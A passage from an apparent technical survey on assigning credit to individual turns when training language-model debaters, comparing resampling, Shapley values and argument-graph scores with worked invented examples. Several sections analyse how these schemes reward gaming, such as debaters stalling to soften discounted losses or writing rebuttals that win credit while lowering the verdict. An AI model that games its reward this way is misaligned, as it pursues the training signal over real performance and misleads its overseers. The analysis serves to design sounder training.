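- Conceding would have won before both judges, while standing firm wins only before X. Standing firm is then worse by 0.5.

Both explanations predict the same log, so collecting more debates of this kind can't show which is right. The trainer can draw conclusions about credit from old transcripts only if nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of turn and the verdict, and if the debater sometimes made each choice in the same situation. Otherwise the trainer has to run the missing debates.

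### The cost in turns and verdicts

The methods differ a good deal in price. These are the totals for one three-turn debate if the trainer wants a credit for every turn:

| Method | Turns written | Transcripts judged |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only credit | 3 | 1 |
| Prefix differences | 3 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, old replies kept | 3 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, later turns replayed | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed-prefix resampling, four versions of each turn | 21 | 10 |

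The last row assumes that the trainer plays each version to the end once. Three new proposals then add nine turns, three new critiques add six, and three new rebuttals add three. The number of extra turns grows roughly with the square of the debate's length. A four-turn debate needs 30 of them, so a training step with 512 such debates would go from 2,048 turns to 17,408.

Prefix differences seem to need less computation by comparison, but they require an accurate judge at every point. With eight independent votes per transcript, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's share of votes has a standard deviation of up to 0.18. The difference between two such shares, at true values of 0.50 and 0.70, has a standard deviation of about 0.24, which is larger than the +0.20 difference to be detected. Using the judge model's probability for each answer, when available, avoids this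 source of noise.

Resampling is noisy too. For n versions of a turn, each played to the end c times, Chen and colleagues derive the variance of a turn's credit as

σ² × n / (c × (n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the final verdict once the turn is fixed. They compare each version with the mean of the others, leaving out its own result, which changes the critic's +0.05 in the example to +0.07. If rebuttals end at 0.60 or at 0 with equal probability, σ² is 0.09. With four critiques and one continuation each, the standard deviation is then 0.35, and a credit of +0.07 means almost nothing. Four continuations each bring it down to 0.17, and sixteen to 0.09.

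More continuations can also change the credit. If four replays after C1 ended at 0.60, 0, 0.60 and 0, C1's average would be 0.30. If the other three critiques still averaged 0.67, C1 would earn +0.37. The original figure was so low because the critic had happened to meet a good rebuttal.

The evidence that this works in practice comes from cooperating agents. Chen and colleagues had one agent plan the solution to each mathematics problem and another write it. They ranked four alternative plans for each problem using four continuations per plan, then compared the ranking with one based on sixteen fresh continuations. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two independent rankings from sixteen continuations agreed at 0.73, so using sixteen instead of four would have improved agreement only slightly. A value model trained on the same kind of data reached only 0.29.

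The rankings were less consistent in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each message into two halves and compared the rankings from each half, the correlation was 0.64 for the two-agent system, 0.46 when the same two agents alternated over four turns, and 0.01 for the opening message in a chain of ten agents. That first agent only restates the problem, so its alternatives barely differ in value. Resampling rebuttals in a debate after the critic has conceded would be wasteful for the same reason. These tasks also had answers that a program could check, whereas a judge's inconsistency would add to σ².

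A trainer can generate fewer turns by letting debates share their opening turns. Two proposals, two critiques of each proposal and two rebuttals to each critique make eight complete debates from 14 turns, while eight separate debates take 24. Every turn then has at least one alternative written from the same point in the debate.

This saving reduces the number of proposals from eight to two. Eight separate debates on one question share that question as their prefix, so comparing each verdict with the group mean already evaluates the first turn by fixed-prefix resampling. Kenton and colleagues deploy only that turn. For them, sharing openings would give fewer comparisons between proposals but better ones between critiques and rebuttals. That would help only if the improved critiques and rebuttals made the verdicts on the proposals accurate enough to make up for the lost comparisons.

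## Shapley values over turns

In the three-turn debate, the rebuttal raises the judge's probability by 0.05 if it follows only the proposal, and by 0.30 if it follows both the proposal and the critique. Leave-one-out credit uses only the 0.30. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages a turn's effect over every possible order of the turns. People often call it the fair way to divide a joint result because no other rule meets the same four conditions.

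### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the value of showing the judge only the turns in a set S. In the example, this is the judge's probability that the proposer is right, minus the 0.50 at which the judge starts, so showing nothing is worth zero. With n turns, the Shapley value of turn i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of turns that leaves out turn i, and |S| is the size of S. The last bracket is what turn i adds to S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the turns in which exactly the turns in S come before i. With three turns, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other turns, and 1/6 when S contains one of them.

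*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates the four conditions, or axioms, that only this formula satisfies together. Applied to a debate, they are:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the total change in the judge's probability.
- **Symmetry:** two turns get equal credit if each would add the same amount to any selection of the other turns.
- **Null player:** a turn that never changes the judge's probability, whatever else the judge has read, gets zero.
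- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two scores, a turn's credit is the sum of its credits under each. If a trainer averages two judges, for instance, each turn gets the average of its two credits.

Efficiency guarantees that the credits add up correctly only for the complete debate. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that fixed numbers, one per contributor, can add up correctly for every group only if the contributors never interact. In the example, each turn's number would have to equal its effect when shown alone, which is +0.20 for P1 and −0.10 for C1. The predicted probability for the two together would then be 0.60, but the judge gives 0.30. Any single credit for a turn therefore loses information about how the turns depend on each other.

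### The calculation

Three turns have six possible orders. Each row lists what each turn adds in one of these orders, using the invented probabilities from the first section.

| Order of arrival | P1 | C1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, C1, P2 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| P1, P2, C1 | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| C1, P1, P2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| C1, P2, P1 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| P2, P1, C1 | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
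| P2, C1, P1 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| **Average** | **+0.117** | **−0.158** | **+0.142** |

The averages add up to +0.10, the change from 0.50 to 0.60. The critique's credit is less than half the size of its prefix difference of −0.40, because the critique does that much damage only when it follows an incomplete proposal that nobody has defended yet. The proposal loses credit in the third row, where the judge reads the critique first and then finds that the proposal does leave out a step.

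Only the first row describes the debate that took place. The other five contribute five-sixths of every credit.

### Who the players are

The axioms determine how to divide the value only after someone has defined the players and v. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) shows how much those definitions matter when paying publishers whose articles an AI system uses in its answers. One rule pays every publisher of a cited fact equally, another pays whoever published it first, and a third pays each publisher for what it added beyond the others. All three are Shapley values of differently defined games.

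In a debate, the trainer can make each turn a player or each debater. The trainer can also leave the opponent's turns out of the division and treat them as part of the situation. These choices give quite different results in the example:

| Players | P1 | P2 | C1 | Total divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three turns | +0.117 | +0.142 | −0.158 | +0.10 |
| The two debaters | +0.225 for both together | | −0.125 | +0.10 |
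| P1 and P2, with C1 always shown | 0 | +0.20 | none | +0.20 |
| P1 and P2, with C1 never shown | +0.20 | +0.05 | none | +0.25 |

If the critique is always present, the proposal gets no credit, because it lowers the probability by 0.10 without the rebuttal and raises it by 0.10 with it. If the critique is never present, the proposal gets most of the credit, but the calculation leaves out the opponent. Treating the critique (C1) as a player mixes these two cases.

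When turns are the players, a contributor may collect several shares of credit by submitting the same material several times, which Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a copier attack in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*. Making the debaters the players avoids this weakness. But with two players, half of the proposer's credit comes from comparing a dialogue containing only its turns with an empty one. This rewards proposals for being convincing when unopposed, which debate was supposed to improve on.

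The debater's credit also still has to reach individual turns. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, describe a way to do this for cooperating teams, although they have not tested it. They calculate a Shapley value for each agent and then have a judge label each of its messages +1, 0 or −1, according to whether the message furthers or counteracts the agent's overall effect. If an agent wrote k messages, a message with label s gets the share

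1/k + λ × (s − the agent's average label),

where λ is at most 0.5. These shares always add up to one. If the judge labelled P1 as 0 and P2 as +1, with λ = 0.5, the proposal would get a quarter of the 0.225 and the rebuttal three-quarters. The Shapley axioms no longer constrain this division, which depends on the judge's labels.

### What the judge reads when a turn is missing

Four of the eight selections in the example keep a turn but omit an earlier one it depends on, so their transcripts are broken like those in the previous section. Computing leave-one-out credit for this debate requires two of these broken transcripts, while the Shapley value requires all four.

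A trainer can avoid this by replacing the missing contributor instead of deleting it. Yang and colleagues keep the original run up to the absent agent's first message. From then on, the absent agent gives a default output, such as an empty message or one from an older, frozen model, and the other agents write new replies. In a debate, the default for an absent critic could be "no objection" or a critique written by a weaker model. The replies then fit together, but the credits depend on which default the trainer chooses.

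Ben-Gal and Tong study which replacements for absent agents keep the training signal unbiased when agents write at the same time without seeing each other's work. If the trainer replaces every absent agent with fresh samples from its current model, the Shapley average is unbiased. If the trainer deletes the absent agents, only the leave-one-out difference is guaranteed to be unbiased, and an average that also uses smaller groups may push training in the wrong direction.

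Debaters usually speak one at a time, so in this framework each turn is its own group. The average then has only one term, which is the expected verdict after the turn minus the expected verdict before it. This difference is the turn's advantage, which fixed-prefix resampling already estimates. The version of the Shapley value with this guarantee therefore adds nothing to the method in the previous section.

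### Orders that could not have happened

Another option is to keep only the orders that make sense. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) describes Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern's 1992 method for doing this, the precedence Shapley value. Arrows between players show which must come before which, and the method averages each player's effect over all orders that follow the arrows.

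Faigle and Kern's precedence value keeps efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but replaces symmetry. If a group of players produces a gain only when all of them are present, the ordinary Shapley value divides that gain equally among them. The precedence value instead divides it in proportion to how often each player is the last of the group to arrive, counting only permitted orders.

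The result for a debate depends on which arrows the trainer draws:

| Rule | Permitted orders | P1 | C1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 | +0.117 | −0.158 | +0.142 |
| P2 must follow C1 | 3 | +0.067 | −0.200 | +0.233 |
| C1 and P2 must follow P1 | 2 | +0.200 | −0.275 | +0.175 |
| Each turn must follow the one before | 1 | +0.200 | −0.400 | +0.300 |

The last rule is natural when every turn answers the previous turn. It allows only one order, so the credits are the prefix differences. If all three turns were necessary to convince the judge, the rebuttal would get all the credit because it comes last. Averaging over orders changes the credits only when some turns are independent, such as when both debaters write their openings at the same time.

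Lee and colleagues add weights that make some permitted orders more likely than others. If C1 and P2 must follow P1, and P2 has three times the weight of C1, P2 comes last 75% of the time, which raises its credit from 0.175 to 0.238. With only one permitted order, the weights have no effect.

The precedence value can lower an argument's share of the credit because of replies that contribute nothing. Suppose arguments A and B convince the judge only when both are present, and either can come first, so each gets half the credit. Now add eight empty replies that must follow A one after another. A gets the credit only when it comes after B, which now happens in one of the ten permitted orders, so its share drops to 10%. Algaba and van den Brink describe a corrected version that counts orders only among the players who jointly produce the gain, which restores A's share to half. A strictly alternating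 debate avoids the problem because it has only one order.

They also describe an alternative that keeps all the orders but changes the values. In a game with a permission structure, a player counts only if everyone it depends on is present. The selection "P1 and P2" is then worth the same as P1 alone, because the rebuttal depends on a critique that is missing. In a chain of replies, this means that each turn shares its prefix difference equally with all the turns before it:

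- P2 gets a third of the rebuttal's +0.30, which is +0.10.
- C1 gets half of its own −0.40 and a third of +0.30, which is −0.10.
- P1 gets all of its own +0.20, half of −0.40 and a third of +0.30, which is +0.10.

These values equal the outcome-only credits with a baseline of 0.50 only because of the numbers in this example. The method doesn't require impossible transcripts, and it assigns an incomplete proposal part of the blame for the damage from the critique it provoked. However, it also penalizes the critic for a third of the rebuttal's success.

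### The cost in judge calls

Each turn can be present or absent, so the judge must evaluate 2ⁿ selections for n turns, which is 8 for three turns, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. If the trainer only deletes turns, the model writes no new text, so the exact calculation is practical for a short debate. With 512 four-turn debates per training step and eight votes per transcript, the judge would cast 65,536 votes instead of 4,096. If the trainer replaces the missing turns and replays the rest, the model must also write new text for many selections.

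For longer debates, a trainer can sample. The steps are:

1. Draw a random order of the turns.
2. Add the turns to the transcript one at a time in that order, asking the judge for a probability after each.
3. Record how much each turn changed the probability.
4. Repeat this for M orders and average the changes for each turn.

Yang and colleagues note that with M sampled orders of n turns, computation grows with M × n instead of 2ⁿ. Every order starts with the empty transcript and ends with the full one, so the judge makes at most M × (n − 1) + 2 evaluations. Twenty orders of a ten-turn debate take up to 182 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for the exact value. For four turns, five sampled orders could take 17, one more than the exact calculation. When permitted orders are hard to list, Lee and colleagues generate them by repeatedly swapping neighbouring turns in an existing order.

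Sampling error adds to the judge's own noise, which averaging over selections partly reduces. With eight independent votes per transcript, the exact Shapley credit of a turn in a three-turn debate has a standard deviation of up to 0.13, compared with up to 0.25 for a prefix difference. But Shapley credits also tend to be smaller, so the proposal's +0.117 would still be hard to distinguish from zero in a single debate.

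Some methods that use the Shapley name avoid most of this computation by skipping the averaging. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, gives the full formula but calculates only one leave-one-out difference for each worker agent.

### Whether fair credit gives good incentives

The Shapley axioms govern how a fixed total is divided among the turns of a finished debate. But a trainer uses the credits to change what the model writes next, and a division that is fair by these axioms can still reward the wrong behaviour.

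Suppose the proposer can choose between two rebuttals. Rebuttal A is the original P2, which supplies the missing step. Rebuttal B ignores the objection and instead repeats the whole solution in a more polished form. The judge finds B very convincing by itself, but less so after the critique. These numbers are invented too:

| Turns shown to the judge | Weight in P2's credit | With rebuttal A | With rebuttal B |
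|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 1/3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| P1 and P2 | 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| C1 and P2 | 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P1, C1 and P2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Shapley credit of P2** | | **+0.142** | **+0.200** |

Training on these credits favours B over A, although B lowers the proposer's actual verdict from 0.60 to 0.50. This happens because the real debate gets only one-third of the weight. In a debate with n turns it gets 1/n, and the rest goes to transcripts that are judged only for the calculation. Outcome-only credit and prefix differences both rank A above B.

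All four axioms hold in this example, so they cannot rule out such incentives. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove a related result for people who build on each other's work. An author can produce a result in several ways. One is worth little but relies only on the author's own contribution, while another is worth far more but relies entirely on a colleague's. If credit satisfies efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity, the author earns a little for the first and nothing for the second, and so chooses the first. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the loss relative to the best option can be arbitrarily large, and that credit based on the order of contributions has the same problem.

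The proof assumes that adding a contributor never reduces the value, but adding a critique can, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to debate. The incentive is still similar. Rebuttal B gets more credit because it duplicates the proposal and so doesn't depend on it.

Doron-Arad and Mossel also find a rule that avoids the conflict by giving up additivity. It divides the final value equally among everyone who could have affected it under at least one of the options, so an author earns the most by maximizing the total. Within one side of a debate, this is close to crediting every turn with the final verdict.

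Shapley credit can still work well when the parts of a result don't respond to each other. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of agents to find contradictions in a shared collection of documents. A team's result was the combined list of its members' reports, so the list was still meaningful without one member's reports. With four agents, 33% of the reported contradictions were correct before training. This fell to 12% when each agent was rewarded for its own success and to 15% when all received the team's reward, because the agents reported more and more doubtful cases. With a reward based mostly on Shapley values, it rose to 58%, and the team also found more of the real contradictions.

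This reward penalised the agent that made each wrong claim, but only because the score itself penalised wrong claims. He and colleagues show that if the score counted only the share of real contradictions found, any claim with some chance of being true would raise it. Shapley credit would then reward agents for guessing. In a debate, it likewise rewards whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong.

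### Opponents do not share a gain

Shapley's theory was designed for players who cooperate. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an escape room in which one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever and the other gains 10 by leaving. Together they are 9 better off, so each should end up with 4.5. Two debaters have no such surplus to divide, because their rewards add up to one whatever they write.

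This also weakens an argument that Yang and colleagues make for Shapley credit. They expect it to discourage sabotage, because an agent that harms the others reduces the total available to everyone. In a debate, however, the critic's job is to reduce the proposer's total. Applying their scheme to a critic with a Shapley value of −0.125 would penalise it as a harmful team member, most heavily for the messages that contributed most to its attack.

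Signed credit fixes this if each debater has its own sign. A transcript's value to the critic is the negative of its value to the proposer, so the Shapley values change sign too. The trainer then gives the proposer +0.117 for P1 and +0.142 for P2, and the critic +0.158 for C1. A good critique can earn positive credit even in a debate that the critic loses. However, efficiency no longer limits the total credit. The three credits add up to 0.417, although the judge's probability changed by only 0.10.

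Game theorists have also developed a Shapley-type value for opponents. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman's version, which adds an axiom about balanced threats, and *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the approach to games played over several steps. The value of a group depends on the margin over the other players that it can guarantee when they play against it. For two debaters with constant-sum rewards, each one's value is the reward it could secure if both played optimally. That could serve as a baseline for each role, but it is the same for every transcript, so a trainer can't use it to determine whether P1 or P2 earned the verdict.

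## Scoring turns by their place in a graph of arguments

Scoring turns by their place in a graph of arguments requires only the finished debate, whereas calculating Shapley values requires the judge to evaluate transcripts of debates that never took place. The trainer marks which turns attack or support which others, then scores each turn by its position in the graph. But that position mostly reflects who replied to whom, which may have little to do with what changed the judge's mind. In the three-turn debate, PageRank, the best-known scoring rule, gives its lowest score to the rebuttal that raised the verdict from 0.30 to 0.60.

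### From transcript to graph

The trainer first chooses what each node represents. If each node is a whole turn, the example has three nodes. If each node is a single claim, P1 might become three or four nodes, and the critique could link to the exact step it disputes. The trainer then has to combine the claims' scores into one score per turn.

A language model next reads pairs of nodes and labels each pair as an attack, a support or neither, sometimes with a weight for the strength of the link. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, do this for statements in student essays. They have the model judge each direction separately, since one statement can support another without the reverse being true. The number of ordered pairs grows quickly, from six for three turns to 210 for fifteen claims.

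Suppose the model finds these links in the example. The weights are invented, like the judge's probabilities.

| Link | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| C1 to P1 | attack | 1 |
| P2 to C1 | attack | 0.6 |
| P2 to P1 | support | 0.4 |

### PageRank on the example

The simplest centrality score is in-strength, the total weight of the links pointing at a node. PageRank also gives more weight to links from important nodes.

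One way to picture it is a reader who moves around the transcript forever. At each step, the reader follows a link with probability 0.85 (the damping factor), choosing among the turn's outgoing links by weight, and otherwise jumps to a random turn. A turn's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there. P1 has no outgoing link, so from P1 the reader always jumps to one of the three turns at random. This gives

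PR(P2) = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × PR(P1)/3.

The other two turns receive this same amount plus whatever arrives through their links:

PR(C1) = PR(P2) + 0.85 × 0.6 × PR(P2) = 1.51 × PR(P2)

PR(P1) = PR(P2) + 0.85 × 0.4 × PR(P2) + 0.85 × PR(C1) = 2.62 × PR(P2).

The three values must add up to one, which determines them:

| Turn | In-strength | PageRank | Change in the judge's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
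| P1 | 1.4 | 0.51 | +0.20 |
| C1 | 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.40 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.19 | +0.30 |

The proposal moved the judge least but scores highest. P2 scores lowest because it ended the debate, so no turn could answer it. If turns can link only to earlier turns, the last turn always has an in-strength of zero and the lowest possible PageRank.

The content of the debate may not affect the scores at all. PageRank uses only the relative weights of a turn's outgoing links, so a strong critique and a weak one both pass everything to their single target. If each turn linked only to the one before it, the turns in every three-turn debate would score 0.47, 0.34 and 0.18, in order. The direction of the links is also a convention. Reversing all three links in the example nearly swaps the scores of the proposal and the rebuttal, giving P1 0.19, C1 0.31 and P2 0.50.

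PageRank makes more sense when a link is an endorsement. *“PageRank” for Argument Relevance* (Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour, 2017) applied it to a large collection of arguments, linking each argument to those whose conclusions it used as premises. The scores correlated with human judgements of relevance. In a debate, most links are attacks, so a high score may only mean that a turn drew a lot of criticism.

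Even endorsement links seem to add little. Feger, Steimann and Meter (2020), in *Structure or Content?*, tested PageRank on the same data, in which seven experts had ranked 110 arguments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, PageRank agreed with the experts at 0.28, while a method that compared the meanings of words reached 0.47. The experts agreed with each other at only 0.36. PageRank's agreement with the experts fell as the damping factor was raised from 0, where links have no influence, to 1, where only links count. The 0.28 also depended on adding up the scores of an argument's premises, as averaging them gave 0.02. A trainer who uses claims as nodes would also have to choose between adding and averaging the scores in each turn, and adding favours turns that contain many claims.

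### The verdict has to supply the sign

PageRank scores are always positive, so they can't show whether a turn should become more or less likely. The natural fix is to multiply each score by the debater's advantage. With a baseline of 0.50, the proposer's advantage is +0.10 and the critic's is −0.10, so P1 gets +0.051, C1 gets −0.029 and P2 gets +0.019. If the judge had given the proposer 0.40 instead, the credits on the same graph would be −0.051, +0.029 and −0.019.

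The credit for all of a debater's turns therefore still has the same sign, as it does with outcome-only credit. Training would discourage even an excellent rebuttal in any debate that the proposer lost, and the graph would affect only how strongly it was discouraged.

The weighting can also remove the main advantage of outcome-only credit, that it trains only for the verdict. If every debate is a simple chain, the weights are constants, and their only effect is that training changes the proposal about 2.6 times as fast as the rebuttal. In other graphs, a turn's weight depends on the replies it receives, so a debater can influence its own weight, for instance by attracting attacks, and the average update no longer points toward better verdicts.

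### Rules in which an attack lowers the score

Researchers in formal argumentation have developed scoring rules, called semantics, that distinguish attacks from supports. Most of these rules build on a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) describe in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*. In Dung's graphs, the only links between arguments are attacks. An argument defends another if it attacks one of that argument's attackers. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and they defend the set against every outside attack.

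In the example, P2 has no attackers, so it is acceptable. It defends P1 by defeating C1, so the proposer wins. But if a fourth turn attacked P2, C1 would be acceptable again and P1 would not. In any chain of replies, the last speaker wins, even if the last reply is weak.

Gradual semantics replace this yes-or-no answer with a number. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, use one called QuAD. Each argument starts with a base score, here 0.5, and the rule then works through the graph, starting with the arguments that have no incoming links:

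- An argument with only attackers has its base score multiplied by (1 − strength) for each attacker.
- An argument with only supporters has the gap between its base score and 1 multiplied by (1 − strength) for each supporter.
- An argument with both gets the average of those two results.

P2 keeps its 0.5. C1 drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. P1 would score 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 with only its attacker and 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 with only its supporter. It gets the average of the two, about 0.56.

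The trainer can also obtain a sign by treating the strength of P1 as a stand-in for the verdict and recalculating it after every turn. That strength starts at 0.50, falls to 0.25 after the critique and rises to 0.56 after the rebuttal. The critic would get +0.25 for C1 and the proposer +0.31 for P2, without any verdict from the judge. But every debate with these three links and base scores of 0.5 would give the same numbers, so any information about the quality of the arguments has to come from the base scores, which a model must estimate.

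Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, propose a rule that uses the weights of the attacks. The strength s of argument j is

sⱼ = (1 + β × total defence of j) / (1 + α × total attack on j).

The total attack on j is the sum of each attacker's strength times the weight of its link. The total defence is the same kind of sum over the arguments that attack j's attackers, using the product of the two weights along the path. The default values are α = 1 and β = 0.6. Arguments can attack each other in circles, so a program starts every strength at 1 and repeats the calculation until the strengths settle. Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths always settle if α and β are small enough. Their default α is too large for the proof to cover dense graphs, but the strengths still settled in every artificial graph they tried.

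With only the attack links in the example, P2 has a strength of 1, C1 has 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.63, and P1 has (1 + 0.6 × 0.6)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.84.

| Turn | PageRank | Dung | QuAD | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.51 | acceptable | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| C1 | 0.29 | not acceptable | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| P2 | 0.19 | acceptable | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Because nothing answers P2, PageRank ranks it last and GRASP ranks it first. In their own experiments, Misra and colleagues had models score every pair of arguments in both directions. An early argument can then count as attacking a later one that contradicts it, so the last turn has no automatic advantage.

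### What GRASP and QuAD have been tested on

GRASP is meant to make model judges agree with one another. Misra and colleagues generated 7,000 arguments on 50 debating motions, some written independently and others in debates where one model argued both sides. Six other models read all the arguments in a debate and ranked them directly. They also scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and GRASP calculated a second ranking from those scores.

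The average rank correlation between two judges was 0.31 to 0.34 when they ranked arguments directly and 0.62 to 0.63 with GRASP. In one debate about police searches, the same argument ranked anywhere from 5th to 20th in the direct rankings, but with GRASP it ranked first for five judges and second for the sixth.

Most of this gain doesn't seem to come from propagating strength through the graph. GRASP's rankings were almost the reverse of the in-strength order, with a correlation of about −0.96. In one variant, which rescales the attack scores first, the correlation was −1.00, and the judges still agreed at 0.60 to 0.61. Sorting the arguments by how little attack they received would have worked nearly as well. Propagation mattered more on small artificial graphs, where Misra and colleagues checked conditions such as whether a defended argument outranks the attacker it was defended against.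 GRASP broke 0.3% of these conditions, while Katz centrality, a measure related to PageRank, broke 23%. But the conditions came from the same idea of strength that GRASP was built to capture.

More importantly for dividing credit, the judges' direct rankings had almost no correlation with in-strength (−0.01 for the independent arguments and 0.07 for the debates). A trainer who used in-strength to divide a verdict across turns would be relying on a measure that apparently played little part in how the judges rated the arguments.

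GRASP did no better at predicting human votes. In 5,717 online debates, it picked the side that voters found more convincing 49.3% of the time. The side opposing the motion won 59% of the debates in the full dataset, so always guessing that side would probably have done better. Other graph scores, including Katz centrality, were right 51% of the time. An older, smaller model had drawn the links for this test, which may explain part of the failure. Misra and colleagues take the result as evidence that withstanding attacks differs from persuading people. Hadoux and colleagues decided against Dung-style semantics in their persuasion system because these rules had often predicted people's reactions poorly in earlier studies.

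Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models rank arguments the way QuAD does. They took 22 graphs that human annotators had made, three from the acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* and the rest from an online debate encyclopedia. They removed the links and gave the arguments to four language models as a plain dialogue. When the prompt simply asked the models to rank the arguments by strength, their rankings correlated with QuAD's at 0.11. With step-by-step reasoning and three worked examples, the correlation rose to 0.46 on the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 on the play.

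The models also relied on the order of the dialogue. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the links, the correlation for one model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the encyclopedia debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play, even with worked examples. All these models date from 2024, and larger ones did better, so current models would probably score higher. The experiment measures agreement with QuAD, not with the truth, so a model that departed from QuAD by marking down a false argument would have scored badly.

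### Errors in the links

All of these scores depend on a model finding the right links, and models still make many mistakes. Baba and Chudziak tested several methods on 2,407 pairs of statements from essays, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds every correct link and no false ones. Their best method had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash debate the uncertain pairs before a stronger model decided. It scored 0.585 averaged over attacks, supports and unrelated pairs, but only 0.427 on attacks alone, and the attack score is imprecise because only 42 of the pairs were attacks. Debating every pair lowered the average to 0.561. Attacks are easier to recognise when the nodes are whole turns in a debate, where the critic's job is to attack the proposal, than when they are single claims.

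Finding the strongest attack is harder than noticing that one exists. Misra and colleagues tested their method on 152 pairs of points and counterpoints that human editors had written. The models gave the true counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the same page. But they ranked the true counterpoint as the strongest attacker only 23% of the time, and among the top five 67% of the time.

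Models also vary in how many attacks they identify. In one debate, some model judges gave a positive attack score to over 95% of all pairs and others to 50–65%. If each side had ten arguments, only 53% of pairs would be between opponents, so the first group would have given positive attack scores to nearly all pairs on the same side. Estimating weights is no easier. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* describes a 2025 system in which small models learned to predict people's ratings, on a three-level scale, of an argument's impact on the claim above it. The predictions were correct for 67% of supporting arguments and 72% of rebuttals.

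Such errors affect some scoring rules more than others. If the model mislabels P2's support for P1 as an attack, QuAD lowers P1's score from 0.56 to 0.19, while PageRank's scores don't change because it ignores the type of link. If the model misses P2's attack on C1, GRASP raises the critique's score from 0.63 to 1.00 and lowers the proposal's from 0.84 to 0.50, so the critique outranks the proposal it failed to defeat. The rules that treat attacks sensibly are therefore also the most affected by the errors models tend to make.

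### Training on graph scores

The closest existing system, described in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), trains a model on the output of an argument graph. One model writes arguments for and against a factual claim, a second gives each argument a base score, and a variant of QuAD combines the scores into a strength for the claim. The reward is highest when this strength matches the correct label of true, false or uncertain. All the arguments about a claim share that reward, so the system doesn't divide credit between turns, and it has no opponent.

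Training the model that writes the arguments raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.1% on one set of claims and from 40.6% to 42.6% on another. Training the model that sets the base scores raised it more, to 67.7% and 46.0%. This fits the calculation above, in which the links alone contained no information about the quality of the arguments.

Other researchers use graphs to credit individual steps, but the nodes are situations rather than arguments. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) merges many runs of a task into one graph and credits each step by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in simulated household tasks, actions on a shortest path to success received an average credit of +0.70, compared with +0.24 for other actions. These methods work because different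 runs pass through the same situations, whereas two debates on the same question rarely have the same transcript beyond the question itself.

No published system appears to train debaters or other dialogue agents on centrality credit. Misra and colleagues mention reward models only as future work for GRASP. Predictions about what centrality credit would teach debaters therefore come from the formulas rather than from training results.

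## What each scheme pays for: stalling, baiting and piggybacking

We can test whether a way of dividing credit leads to bad habits by changing one debater's behaviour without changing the verdict, then recalculating the credit. If the debater now gets more, training will reinforce the new behaviour even though it didn't help the debater win. Plain outcome-only credit always passes this test because it rewards only the verdict. The other schemes can fail, and so can outcome-only credit once a trainer adds discounting or length normalisation.

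### Stalling by adding turns

Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every turn before the reward arrives. With γ = 0.9, a verdict four turns away counts for 0.9⁴ = 0.656 of its value, and one six turns away for 0.531. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a debater who is going to lose can improve its reward from −0.656 to −0.531 by prolonging the debate by two turns. The winner's reward falls by the same 0.125, from +0.656 to +0.531.

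Whether stalling helps a debater depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Subtracting 0.5 from both debaters' rewards doesn't change either one's best move without discounting, but it can with discounting. A debater on course to get a quarter of the judge's votes receives 0.164 if the debate ends after four turns and 0.133 if it ends after six, so it does better to lose quickly. If the trainer subtracts 0.5 before discounting, the same debater receives −0.164 or −0.133 and does better to lose slowly. Discounting the advantage instead of the reward also favours slow defeats, because the advantage is negative for any debater doing worse than its baseline.

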